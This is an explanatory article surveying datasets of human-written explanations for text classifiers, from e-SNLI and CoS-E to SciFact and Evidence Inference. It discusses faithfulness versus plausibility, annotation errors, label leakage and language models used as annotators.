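# Explanation datasets for language models: whether rationales and long-form answers make predictions reliable and checkable

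## What counts as an explanation of a classifier's label?

Text classification means sorting texts into fixed categories, called labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. To train a classifier, researchers usually have annotators, often crowd workers, read thousands of texts and choose a label for each. A language model then learns from these pairs of texts and labels how to label new texts. An explanation dataset also includes a reason why each label fits its text.

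Much of the research on explanation datasets uses a task called natural language inference. The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if it does neither. One widely used collection of such pairs is the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). According to *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020), the premises were existing image captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels, which produced about 570,000 pairs. The labels are matters of judgement. In an example on the Stanford NLP Group's project page, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, the premise describes an older and a younger man smiling, and the hypothesis describes two men laughing at cats. The pair is labelled "neutral", which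 four annotators chose; one chose "entailment".

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) adds crowd workers' explanations to labeled premise-hypothesis pairs. In one pair, the premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track", the hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard", and the label is "contradiction". *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 explanation datasets, uses this pair to illustrate what an explanation can look like.

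### Three forms of explanation

The e-SNLI workers saw the two sentences with their label and first marked the words they considered essential to the label. For a contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence. In the race-dog pair, "track" and "yard" are the natural candidates. Such a selection from the input is called a highlight. Highlights can be words, phrases or whole sentences, and fact-checking researchers often call them evidence.

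The workers then wrote a sentence of their own, building on the words they had marked. For the race dog it reads: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." This is a free-text explanation, and it contains something that neither the premise nor the hypothesis does, a piece of general knowledge about yards. A highlight directs the eye to two places and leaves the reader to supply that knowledge. The written sentence is also more candid than the label. "Usually" admits that some yard somewhere may have a track in it, while "contradiction" admits nothing of the kind. (The literature often calls both highlights and free-text explanations "rationales", which hides the difference.)

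A structured explanation is also in words, but has to keep to a fixed form. Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018), in *WorldTree*, wrote explanations for 1,680 multiple-choice science questions from American elementary schools, where the answer options play the part of labels. One question asks what happens as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases, and the correct option is that liquid water becomes water vapour. The explanation is a chain of small facts:

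- As a molecule's kinetic energy increases, temperature will increase.
- Temperature is a measure of heat energy.
- To add means to increase.
- Boiling means changing from a liquid into a gas by adding heat energy.
- Water is a kind of liquid.
- Above 100 degrees Celsius, water is a gas called water vapour.
- Matter is made of molecules.

Each fact must share a word with the question, the answer or another fact, so that a program can trace the links from question to answer. This is why the explanation includes the odd third line, which only links "adding heat energy" to "increase". Jansen and colleagues also tag every fact with its role. The sentences on kinetic energy and on boiling are central, those about water connect the general principle to this case, and the one about matter is background that the inference doesn't need. Explanations in WorldTree average 6.3 facts.

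Language models now also produce chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer, which people read as an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, treats this reasoning as a form of explanation alongside highlights and free text. Researchers introduced it mainly to make answers more accurate. Whether it also explains why the model answered as it did depends on what "why" means.

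### The reason for a label and the cause of a prediction

Wiegreffe and Marasović define an explanation as an answer to the question "Why does this input have this label?" Hase and Bansal (2021) use almost the same definition in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, where they count as explanations the kind of data one might collect by asking a person that question. They concede that machine learning has no consistent definition of the term.

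An explanation of a classifier's label can say why the label is correct or how the model arrived at it. For the race-dog pair, anyone who knows about dogs, tracks and yards can explain why the label "contradiction" is correct. Explaining how a model arrived at that label requires describing its computation. The e-SNLI explanations can only be of the first kind, because the workers who wrote them had no model to examine.

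A good reason for a label may not be the cause of a classifier's prediction. Camburu and colleagues cite a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that a classifier which reads only the hypothesis, not the premise, labels 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, about twice the rate of guessing. It can do so because some words in the hypotheses occur mostly with one label, as "nobody" and "sleeping" do with contradiction. Suppose that such a classifier labels the race-dog pair a contradiction. The sentence about race tracks would still be a good reason for the label, but it could not be the cause of the prediction, because the classifier never received the word "track".

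This difference leads to two standards for explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. People can judge plausibility because they know the subject, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. For a similar reason, nobody can write correct answers to score faithfulness against. Newer and more capable models have not removed this difficulty. Sun still describes a model's decision process as not directly observable, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which make different assumptions and can disagree.

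A plausible explanation can help its reader even when it is unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but the highlights would misrepresent which words mattered to the prediction. Sun accordingly treats utility, the help an explanation gives with a concrete goal, as a separate property. The imaginary system might be good enough for a person who only has to accept or reject an answer, but it would be useless to an engineer looking for the source of an error. It would be dangerous in Jacovi and Goldberg's other example, in which a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation shows what actually produced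 the forecast.

Plausibility and faithfulness conflict most clearly when the model's prediction is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as the power to convince whether or not the model was correct, and treats the pursuit of it as an ethical issue. A faithful explanation of a mistake should often look strange, because the model relied on something it should not have, and that strangeness would alert a reader. A system built to sound convincing removes it. Full faithfulness is still probably impossible, because an explanation simplifies the model's process, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

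### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A practical advantage of highlights over written explanations is that a researcher can delete them from the input, or delete everything else, and see whether the prediction changes. These deletions test two properties. A highlight is sufficient if the highlighted text alone yields the label. It is comprehensive if it contains all the evidence, so that the remaining text no longer yields the label.

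Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the reviewer will not "waste any more words on it". The phrase "extraordinarily horrendous" is sufficient for the label "negative", but it is not comprehensive, because the remark about wasting words also indicates that label. In their view, a human highlight must be sufficient to count as a valid explanation, but need not be comprehensive. If a review contains the word "great" twice, marking one occurrence is enough to justify the label "positive". Comprehensiveness matters when the aim is to test a model, because the model may have relied on the unmarked occurrence.

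Both properties depend on whether the reader is a person or a model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, applies them to models. It measures whether a highlight holds enough signal for the model's prediction and whether it captures everything the prediction needed. A highlight that is enough for a person can fail the first test. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives an example from e-SNLI in which a man sits on a couch and the hypothesis has him "laying down" on it. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which would be enough for most people. When the classifier received only those words, its confidence in its original prediction collapsed, giving a sufficiency score of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had not learned that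 sitting excludes lying down. A low score can thus reflect a gap in the highlight or in the classifier, and the two cannot be distinguished from the score alone.

### What explanation data is for

Wiegreffe and Marasović identify three uses for human explanations. Researchers can use them as an extra training signal to help a model predict labels, as examples that teach a model to explain its own predictions, and as a reference for scoring the explanations that models produce.

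Hase and Bansal distinguish several ways to use explanations as an extra training signal. An explanation can be a target, which the model learns to produce along with the label. It can be an additional input, which the model receives with the text. It can also be a prior that constrains what the model may learn, for instance by pushing it to give weight to the words that people highlighted. Using explanations as input is risky because written explanations tend to reveal the label, so a classifier that reads them at test time may only be copying a person's answer.

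None of these uses requires the human explanation to be faithful to any model, and none makes a model's explanations faithful. A model trained on e-SNLI to write sentences like the one about race tracks learns what people find reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg use a text generator trained on human explanations as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. Scoring a model's explanations against human ones has the same limit. DeYoung and colleagues note that agreement between a model's highlights and those of annotators does not show that the model relied on those words.

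### Labels with nothing to highlight

Some labels are correct because of what a text lacks. Carton and colleagues examined WikiAttack, a set of comments by Wikipedia editors in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. The highlights cover 35% of the words on average in comments that contain an attack and less than 5% in comments that don't. The second figure is low, as expected, because a "no attack" label means there is no attack to highlight. The tests described above give odd results for such comments. One friendly comment has no highlights but still scores 0.971 for sufficiency, because the classifier predicts "no attack" even when its input is blank.

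Neutral sentence pairs pose the same problem in a milder form. In e-SNLI, highlights cover close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs but 16% in neutral ones, partly because workers could mark only words in the hypothesis for neutral pairs. If the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts and the hypothesis says that a man in white shorts runs on the sidewalk, an annotator can highlight the running and the sidewalk, but the highlights do not show that the premise mentions neither. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that highlights cannot justify neutral labels and that only the written explanations do. A written explanation can state what the premise leaves open. For a premise in which a woman stands behind a child on a swing, and a hypothesis about a mother and her daughter, an e-SNLI worker wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

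The difficulty limits what benchmarks can cover. FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, has a label for claims that the sources offer too little information to judge. DeYoung and colleagues included only supported and refuted claims in ERASER, so the benchmark does not score a classifier's reasons for withholding judgement. Those may be among the reasons people most need to see when they use a tool to check facts. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers to ask whether highlighting can explain the label before they collect highlights.

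### What people can and cannot explain

*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) draws on psychology to question whether people can say why a label is correct, as has been assumed so far. It begins with what "explanation" means. Suppose the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the text introduces the album in one sentence and gives a release date for "it" in the next. An annotator who marks the two sentences has supplied evidence. An annotator who writes that "it" refers to the album, and that the date is therefore the album's release date, has supplied what Tan calls a proximal mechanism, a partial account of how the text leads to the label. A third kind of explanation is a procedure, such as finding married couples in news reports by looking for the words "and his wife" between two names. Someone can apply that rule without understanding why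 it works.

In Tan's view, evidence alone does not explain a label because it leaves out how one gets from the marked words to the label. *LiTEx* (2025), a study of how people justify inference labels, supports this view by showing that the same highlight can accompany different written explanations, and the same explanation can accompany different highlights. Readers generally can't be sure from a highlight alone what its author was thinking, although "track" and "yard" leave little room for doubt.

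Annotators also answer different questions from one dataset to the next. "Why does this text have this label?" is too open for a crowd worker, so researchers ask something more concrete. Tan compares two projects on the sentiment of reviews. Annotators in one were asked for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, and in the other for all words that reflect the sentiment. FEVER's annotators had to consider whether the selected sentences, on their own, gave them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. FEVER's wording requires sufficiency, "all words" requires comprehensiveness, and "most important" strictly requires neither. A model may therefore score well against one dataset's annotations and badly against another's without being any worse at explaining.

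Tan's deeper objection is that explaining a label takes more understanding than choosing it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the ignition key, but few can explain in detail why. An annotator may likewise choose the right label without being able to explain it well. The problem is worst when labels record real-world outcomes rather than human judgements, such as the popularity of a message or the effect of a medical treatment, because people may not even be able to predict these outcomes. Tan also cites a classic finding by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people's reports on their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. For example, people making admission decisions can cite legitimate information to justify a preference that is actually based on race.

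The finding about self-reports applies less to a dataset like e-SNLI than it might seem to. The e-SNLI workers were justifying a label they had been given, and Tan accepts that judgements of entailment follow shared guidelines more than private impressions. But people who can justify any label they are given can also justify a wrong one. Tan observes that people do this, and treats it as a reason to be sceptical of human explanations both as training material and as a reference.

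The remaining objection, that human explanations are incomplete, applies to every dataset, because nobody sets out every step from first principles. One e-SNLI worker, asked why men who appear to attend a gay pride festival are attending a festival, repeated that they are attending the festival. It is hard to see what else the worker could have added. Jansen and colleagues treat completeness as relative to the reader. In their example, the question is which feature would best help a tree survive a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. A science teacher needs to be told only that bark is a protective covering. A pupil also needs to know that thicker objects resist damage better, and a five-year-old also needs to know that fire harms trees. An even more detailed explanation would add that protecting a living thing helps it survive. WorldTree aims for a level of detail between these last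 two explanations, on the grounds that a system in training needs most things spelled out. Tan agrees that incomplete explanations can be very useful, provided that researchers find out what people tend to leave out.

A label can have more than one valid explanation. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) gives an example in which annotators agree that a pair is a contradiction but use different kinds of reasoning. Most datasets in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review record a single explanation per item, so a model will lose marks for giving a different valid one.

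## How are explanation datasets made, and what errors do they carry?

People wrote or marked the explanations in more than 90% of the datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed. Most of these people were crowd workers, paid for small tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some researchers write the explanations themselves, as Jansen and colleagues did for WorldTree, and specialised material such as clinical trial reports usually requires experts. A few datasets extract their explanations automatically from existing text. LIAR-PLUS, for example, uses the concluding paragraphs of online fact-checking articles.

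Three crowdsourced datasets, e-SNLI, CoS-E and HateXplain, show how explanation datasets are made and where they go wrong. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, short for Common Sense Explanations, which is built on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) gathered posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab and had workers label each one hateful, offensive or normal.

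| Dataset | Items | Form | Explanations per item | Who chose the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | about 569,000 sentence pairs | highlight and free text | 1 for training pairs, 3 for validation and test pairs | earlier annotators |
| CoS-E | 8,560 questions (version 1.0) or 10,962 (version 1.11) | highlight and free text | 1 | earlier crowd workers |
| HateXplain | 20,148 posts | highlight | 2 or 3 for hateful and offensive posts, none for normal ones | the dataset's own annotators, by majority vote |

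### Explaining someone else's label

The e-SNLI and CoS-E workers justified labels other people had chosen. This works only if the worker agrees with the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that people often disagree about natural language inference, and that an annotator who is unsure of a label can offer at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess. An e-SNLI worker who thought the pair about men laughing at cats was an entailment, as one of the original annotators did, would still have had to argue for "neutral".

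The workers who wrote CoS-E's explanations saw each question, its options and the correct answer, and had to explain why that answer was the most appropriate. Some did so by ruling out the other options, which Rajani and colleagues took as a sign that even people find many of the questions hard to reason about.

HateXplain comes closer to recording people's own reasons. Three workers labelled each post, and if the majority found it hateful or offensive, workers highlighted the words that justified the final label. Mathew and colleagues tried to return each post to the workers who had labelled it, but could not always do so. Even when they could, a worker might have had to justify a label they had voted against.

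In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) avoided the problem by having every annotator explain their own label. Their dataset, LiveNLI, covers only 122 items but has at least ten explanations for each. These explanations confirm that differences between people's labels can be systematic.

### Instructions and checks

Camburu and colleagues gave the e-SNLI workers detailed rules. For an entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that did not appear in the premise. For the other two labels, one good reason was enough. Explanations had to make sense on their own, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women". The web page rejected explanations of fewer than three words and copies of the premise or hypothesis. Workers had to reuse at least half of the words they highlighted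 and add others, because an explanation should connect the highlighted words.

The researchers graded 1,000 randomly chosen explanations by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. The error rate was 9.6% overall but 19.6% for entailment. Workers had an incentive to keep their answers short, so they often gave one reason where the rules required several. Many entailed hypotheses also nearly repeat part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

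CoS-E had fewer rules. Workers had to highlight at least one word of the question and write at least four words that were not simply copied from the question or the options. HateXplain relied more on selecting workers. Of the 621 people in a trial round, Mathew and colleagues kept the 253 who classified posts accurately.

### Templates

While grading, Camburu and colleagues noticed that some workers had copied the full premise and hypothesis into a stock phrase, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which repeats the label without giving a reason for it. They listed 56 such templates, searched the dataset for explanations fewer than ten edits away from one of them, and collected new explanations for the 11% of items that matched. Some copying remained, and for *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar later discarded every training item whose explanation contained the whole premise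 or the whole hypothesis, which left about 532,000 items.

Most of the remaining explanations still follow a pattern. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) list 28 templates that cover most of e-SNLI: 13 for entailment, such as "X is a type of Y", 6 for neutral, such as "Not all X are Y", and 9 for contradiction, such as "X cannot be Y". Annotators were not told to use them. The researchers consider them a natural consequence of the task, which seems right. "A dog is a type of animal" is about as good an explanation as anyone could give for why a dog being in the park means that an animal is in the park. These 28 templates are filled in with the particular words that determine the label, whereas the 56 rejected templates can be filled in only with whole sentences that the reader has already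 seen.

Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore advise against discarding explanations just because they look alike. They suggest that researchers first run a small study of how people explain the task, then build any structure they find into the instructions.

The templates are useful, but each of the 28 belongs to one label, so the wording tends to reveal the label. This problem is known as label leakage. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier that read only the explanation, without the two sentences, and it predicted the right label 96.8% of the time. A model can therefore learn which phrase goes with a label without learning which facts belong in that phrase.

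The 2019 study looked for contradictions in the explanations of a model trained on e-SNLI. It changed the model's explanations into their opposites by swapping templates or removing "not", then searched for new hypotheses that would make the model write the altered versions. Given a premise about a family walking with a soldier, the model explained one label with "A family is a group of people" and another with "A family is not a group of people". The study found an estimated 443 distinct contradictions with realistic hypotheses, starting from 9,824 test pairs. It found none by reading samples of the model's ordinary explanations, so they were uncommon.

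### Repeated and nonsensical explanations

In version 1.11 of CoS-E, 529 questions have the same misspelled explanation, "rivers flow trough valleys", which Wiegreffe and Marasović think probably came from a single annotator. It is four words long, the minimum allowed. Another 134 questions have "health complications", which is too short and should have been rejected, and 522 have some variant of "this word is the most relevant". Together, these explanations make up about 11% of the dataset.

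The remaining explanations are often poor too. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) took 100 items from each of several datasets and asked five people per item whether the explanation supported the answer. The majority accepted 78% of e-SNLI's explanations but only 16% of CoS-E's. The researchers also trained a language model on each dataset to write explanations, and people accepted more of these, 90% for e-SNLI and a still poor 30% for CoS-E. A model can therefore learn to write somewhat better explanations than those in its training data, presumably because a pattern is easier to learn than random nonsense.

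Faults like these do more harm when the dataset is used to score other explanations. A common metric is BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a text shares with one or more reference texts. Narang and colleagues wrote some CoS-E explanations themselves, which scored 0.51 against the dataset's own, while their model's explanations scored 5.17. They thought it more likely that the model had picked up quirks of the dataset than that its explanations were better than theirs.

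A single worker can do more damage to a dataset when nobody limits how many items one person explains. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite this risk in e-SNLI, but they mistakenly report that its workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each. The original paper by Camburu and colleagues gives an average of 86 for 6,325 workers. At 860 each, those workers would have written more than five million explanations, far more than the dataset contains.

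The worry behind the mistake is still reasonable, because some workers wrote far more than others. They wrote 86 explanations each on average, with a standard deviation of 403, which is possible only if at least one person wrote nearly 2,000. Geva and colleagues, whom Wiegreffe and Marasović cite, found that models can learn the habits of individual annotators when a dataset has only one annotator for every 100 to 1,000 examples. Such a model does well on test items written by the same people and worse on items written by others.

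### Missing evidence and low agreement

A correct explanation can still be a poor standard for scoring or training models if it is incomplete. The e-SNLI rules let workers stop after one good reason for a contradiction or neutral label, so many highlights leave out other evidence. A model that marks all the evidence loses points for the words the worker left unmarked, and training a model to match the highlights teaches it that those words do not matter.

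It can be hard to tell which datasets have this problem. DeYoung and colleagues thought FEVER's highlights contained all the evidence, while Carton and colleagues expected some to be missing. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that nobody should guess whether highlights are complete from a general description of how a dataset was made.

Mathew and colleagues found the posts in HateXplain by searching for words on a list, which probably explains why a few words dominate the highlights. The three most common words in the hate speech highlights appear in 30% of all hateful posts, and the three most common in the offensive highlights appear in 47% of offensive posts. The dataset is probably less useful for learning about hostility expressed in ordinary language.

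Written explanations are hard to evaluate because good ones can differ completely in wording. Camburu and colleagues compared the third explanation of each e-SNLI test pair with the first two and got a BLEU score of only 22.5. One of their models scored 22.4, almost the same as a person. But when they read its explanations for the first 100 test pairs, only 35% were correct among the pairs it had labelled correctly. BLEU was therefore no guide to whether an explanation was wrong or just worded differently. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), researchers who evaluate models on e-SNLI therefore usually pick 50 to 100 items and compare the explanations by hand.

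Low agreement does not by itself show that a dataset is bad. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend reporting it alongside ratings of how plausible the explanations are. If people disagree but all their explanations are plausible, the items probably have several good explanations. If the ratings are also low, the problem is the quality of the work.

### Proposed remedies

Wiegreffe and Marasović's main proposal is to collect explanations in two steps, a method they call collect-and-edit. One group of workers, or a program, drafts the explanations, and other workers then correct them. A few projects already had a second group judge explanations and throw out the bad ones. Editing keeps the items that judging would discard, and brings more than one person's view into each explanation. The original drafts also serve as examples of bad explanations.

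Most of the evidence for editing comes from related tasks. In one experiment that Wiegreffe and Marasović cite, Bowman and colleagues had workers edit hypotheses for natural language inference instead of writing them from scratch, and the edited hypotheses contained fewer telltale patterns. Explanations seem likely to benefit in the same way, but the experiment did not test them.

The SNLI-VE dataset is better evidence of what happens when nobody checks. Researchers made it by replacing the captions that serve as SNLI's premises with the photos they describe. The people who wrote the hypotheses had never seen the photos, so many items no longer made sense. A later dataset, e-SNLI-VE, adds the explanations from e-SNLI and corrects the neutral pairs in the validation and test data, but its training data still has the errors.

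Close supervision also helps. For VCR, a dataset of questions about images, workers had to pass an exam before starting, and the lead author reviewed their work every 48 hours. The explanations average 16 words, and nearly all are unique.

Collecting several explanations for each item makes scoring fairer, because a model can match any of them. It can also improve the training signal. Mathew and colleagues average the highlights for each post, so a word marked by everyone counts for more than a word marked by one person. Collecting more explanations also costs more, which may be why e-SNLI has three for each test pair but only one for each training pair. Using fewer training items to offset the cost might be acceptable. When Narang and colleagues trained their model on only 100 CoS-E explanations, its explanations were about as good as when it trained on all of them. Highlights needed far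 more examples. With 100 explanations for film reviews, the model's score fell almost to zero.

The easiest remedy is to publish the exact instructions, or screenshots of what the workers saw. Later users could then tell which rules suited one project and which apply to every explanation. For example, e-SNLI workers had to write self-contained explanations, but an explanation that refers back to the text can be just as valid.

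### Language models as annotators

Language models can now write some of the explanations. In an early attempt in 2020, Narang and colleagues trained a model on the explanations in e-SNLI and had it explain MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts but no explanations. People accepted 82% of the model's explanations. Newer models need only instructions and a few examples.

For *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) needed highlights for film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and for sentences that break a rule of grammar. To choose an annotator, they gave HateXplain posts to four models from 2024 or earlier and compared the words each model marked with the words people had marked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. They then marked 30 examples of each new task by hand and tried seven versions of the instructions.

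With the best instructions for film reviews, the model found 77% of the words that people had marked, but people had marked only 58% of the words it chose. For grammar, the figures were 92% and 85%. Grammatical errors are usually in one place, whereas a reviewer's opinion can show in many words. Some of the model's extra words in the film reviews may be mistakes, and others may be evidence that people left out. A comparison with human highlights cannot separate the two, even with a stronger model, so flaws in the highlights affect the scores.

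The people who check the model's work may not be fully independent of it either. According to the main text of Mihaila and colleagues' *LIME-LLM*, two people labelled the test items independently, but according to an appendix they verified highlights that a language model had produced. Their agreement on film reviews was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If both people started from the same draft, some of their agreement comes from the draft. The paper compares the 0.84 with 0.46 for HateXplain, but Mathew and colleagues report the 0.46 alongside the votes on labels, not the highlights. The main text and appendix of *LIME-LLM* also name different versions of Claude as the annotator, which shows that published instructions matter just as much when the annotator is a model.

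The model had to predict the label as well as mark the words, and in the last step Mihaila and colleagues kept an item only if the prediction matched the dataset's label. This left 5,971 film reviews and 2,426 sentences for training. The filter removes arguments for a wrong answer, and unlike the e-SNLI workers, the model did not have to justify whatever label it was shown.

The filter does not check the highlights themselves. A model that labelled the race-dog pair a contradiction and marked "white" and "runs" would pass. With only two labels, a random guess passes half the time. The filter also removes items that are difficult for the model and items where the dataset's own label is wrong or debatable, so the remaining items are probably easier than the original data. Mihaila and colleagues added a light manual check for incoherent highlights, but a coherent highlight can still mark the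 wrong words.

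## Which scientific datasets include explanations?

Only 13 of the 65 datasets in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review deal with science or health, not counting one that uses images to test reasoning about physics. Eight of the 13 contain school science questions, and many of these draw on one another. WorldTree appears in two versions, and crowd workers wrote OpenBookQA's questions starting from WorldTree facts. Four more cover research papers, but three of these are versions of Evidence Inference and the fourth is SciFact, so a researcher in 2021 who wanted research papers with both labels and reasons had two collections to choose from. The last of the 13 is PubHealth, a collection of public health claims.

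The review has a companion website where anyone can propose additions, but it has not kept up with new datasets. Its *Structured Explanations* page, for explanations in a fixed form, has gained only COPA-SSE, a dataset about everyday cause and effect. The page for free-text explanations has gained COPA-SSE and a set of analogies. Neither page lists MedMCQA (2022) or CasiMedicos-Arg (2024), two medical datasets with written explanations.

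### Labels without reasons

Labels without explanations are much easier to obtain. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Shaik, Sadat and colleagues, 2025) describes two collections of sentence pairs from computer science papers, SciNLI and MSciNLI, with 101,412 and 127,320 training pairs. A program labelled the training pairs. It looked for neighbouring sentences where the second begins with a linking phrase, chose a label to fit the phrase and then deleted the phrase. "However" gives the label "contrasting", "therefore" gives "reasoning", and phrases showing that one sentence restates, generalises or narrows the other give "entailment". For "neutral", the program paired sentences from different places in the same paper. People labelled only the pairs used for validation and testing.

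Shaik and colleagues used the same method for their benchmark, MisMatched, which has 2,700 sentence pairs from psychology, engineering and public health. Three annotators with knowledge of the field judged each pair. The researchers kept the 2,791 of 3,253 pairs where the annotators' verdict matched the program's, then trimmed the set to equal numbers per label. A dataset made this way can be very large and still contain no explanations. In one pair, the first sentence reports that certain genes and viruses occur mainly in human sewage, and the second concludes that the genes can serve as a proxy for the risk from sewage-borne germs. The deleted "therefore" shows that the first sentence supports the second, but not why. A reader still has to work out that a gene from sewage indicates the presence of sewage, and so probably of whatever else sewage carries.

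*Emerging categories in scientific explanations* (Magnifico and Barbu, 2025) presents 272 explanatory sentences from biotechnology and biophysics papers, which people sorted by type, such as cause, mechanism or contrast. The sentences explain natural phenomena, so they don't help explain why a text belongs in a category. Sorting them was difficult, and agreement reached 0.667, where 1 is perfect, only after the researchers merged six types into three.

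### SciFact: claims and abstracts

In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built SciFact from sentences in which one biomedical paper cites another. Annotators turned each sentence into up to three short claims without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Other annotators then read the abstract and decided whether it supports the claim, refutes it or gives too little information. The dataset has 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts, many included only to make the relevant ones harder to find. Most annotators were life sciences students, and the rest were experts in natural language processing.

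For every "supports" or "refutes" label, the annotators had to mark the smallest set of sentences that an expert, knowing the rest of the abstract, would accept as sufficient evidence for the label. If there was more than one such set, they had to mark them all. Of the 995 pairs of a claim and an abstract with evidence, 443 have two or three alternative sets, and a model can earn credit for any of them. About 94% of the sets contain a single sentence. When a second person annotated 232 pairs independently, agreement was 0.75 on the labels and 0.71 on the sentences, which is good for material this technical.

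The highlights omit the knowledge that connects them to the claim. For example, the finding that feeding rapamycin to adult *Drosophila* extends their life span is labelled "supports" for the claim that rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies. A biologist knows that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly and accepts a longer life as a sign of slower ageing, but the dataset includes neither step. Other items require knowledge of statistics. A reader has to know what a hazard ratio of 9.29 means to see that weight-loss surgery improves the resolution of diabetes.

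A SciFact label also describes one abstract, not the overall state of the evidence. Wadden and colleagues decided against labelling claims as true or false because that would take a team of experts and a systematic review. During the COVID-19 pandemic, their system found one abstract supporting and one abstract opposing the claim that the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir had shown favourable results against coronavirus.

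The refuted claims are the least natural part of the dataset. Scientists seldom cite a paper for the opposite of what it found, so an expert in language processing wrote negated versions of existing claims, trying to avoid obvious cues such as "not". This seems to have worked, since a model that saw only the claims chose the right label 44.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% for a similar model that also saw the evidence. But no scientist made these errors, so they may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

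One of the paper's examples shows how much expertise such labels require. The claim is that inhibiting glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase impairs fat production, the evidence is that suppressing "6PGD" increased it, and the label is "refutes". But 6PGD usually stands for 6-phosphogluconate dehydrogenase, a different enzyme. If the abstract means that enzyme, it does not refute the claim, and the label should be "no information".

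### Evidence Inference: one trial, many results

Clinical trial reports usually compare several treatments on several outcomes, so a single label for a whole report would mean little. Each item in Evidence Inference therefore has a prompt naming a treatment, a comparator (such as another drug or a placebo) and an outcome. The label records whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019, *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*) hired 16 doctors through the freelancing website Upwork. Ten wrote prompts with answers and evidence, three answered the same prompts from scratch, and three checked the results.

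One item comes from a trial of drugs for type 2 diabetes:

- **Treatment:** liraglutide (1.8 mg) plus glimepiride
- **Comparator:** rosiglitazone plus glimepiride
- **Outcome:** the ratio of proinsulin to insulin
- **Label:** significantly decreased
- **Evidence:** a sentence reporting that reductions in this ratio "were greater" with either dose of liraglutide (1.2 or 1.8 mg) than with rosiglitazone or placebo.

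To get from the article to the label, a reader first has to find this sentence among several thousand words. The sentence covers two doses and two comparators, so the reader must pick out one comparison of four and interpret "reductions were greater" as "decreased". The reader also has to know that both groups took glimepiride, which the sentence doesn't mention. The label is "significantly decreased", but the sentence, as Lehman and colleagues quote it, doesn't mention statistical significance either. It shows where in the article to look, but someone checking the label would have to read further.

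In 67% of the articles, the label differs between prompts about the same article. In one trial, for example, infliximab made no significant difference to period pain compared with a placebo, but patients who received it took significantly more painkillers. The evidence therefore has to fit the question as well as the article, and a classifier that relies on a report's generally hopeful tone will get many such items wrong.

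Even doctors needed practice, and three of them reached an agreement of only 0.58 on the first 93 prompts. After receiving personal feedback, they reviewed the same prompts again and reached 0.84. They reached 0.75 on 113 new prompts. The checkers later rejected 6.7% of the answers and 7.1% of the evidence snippets.

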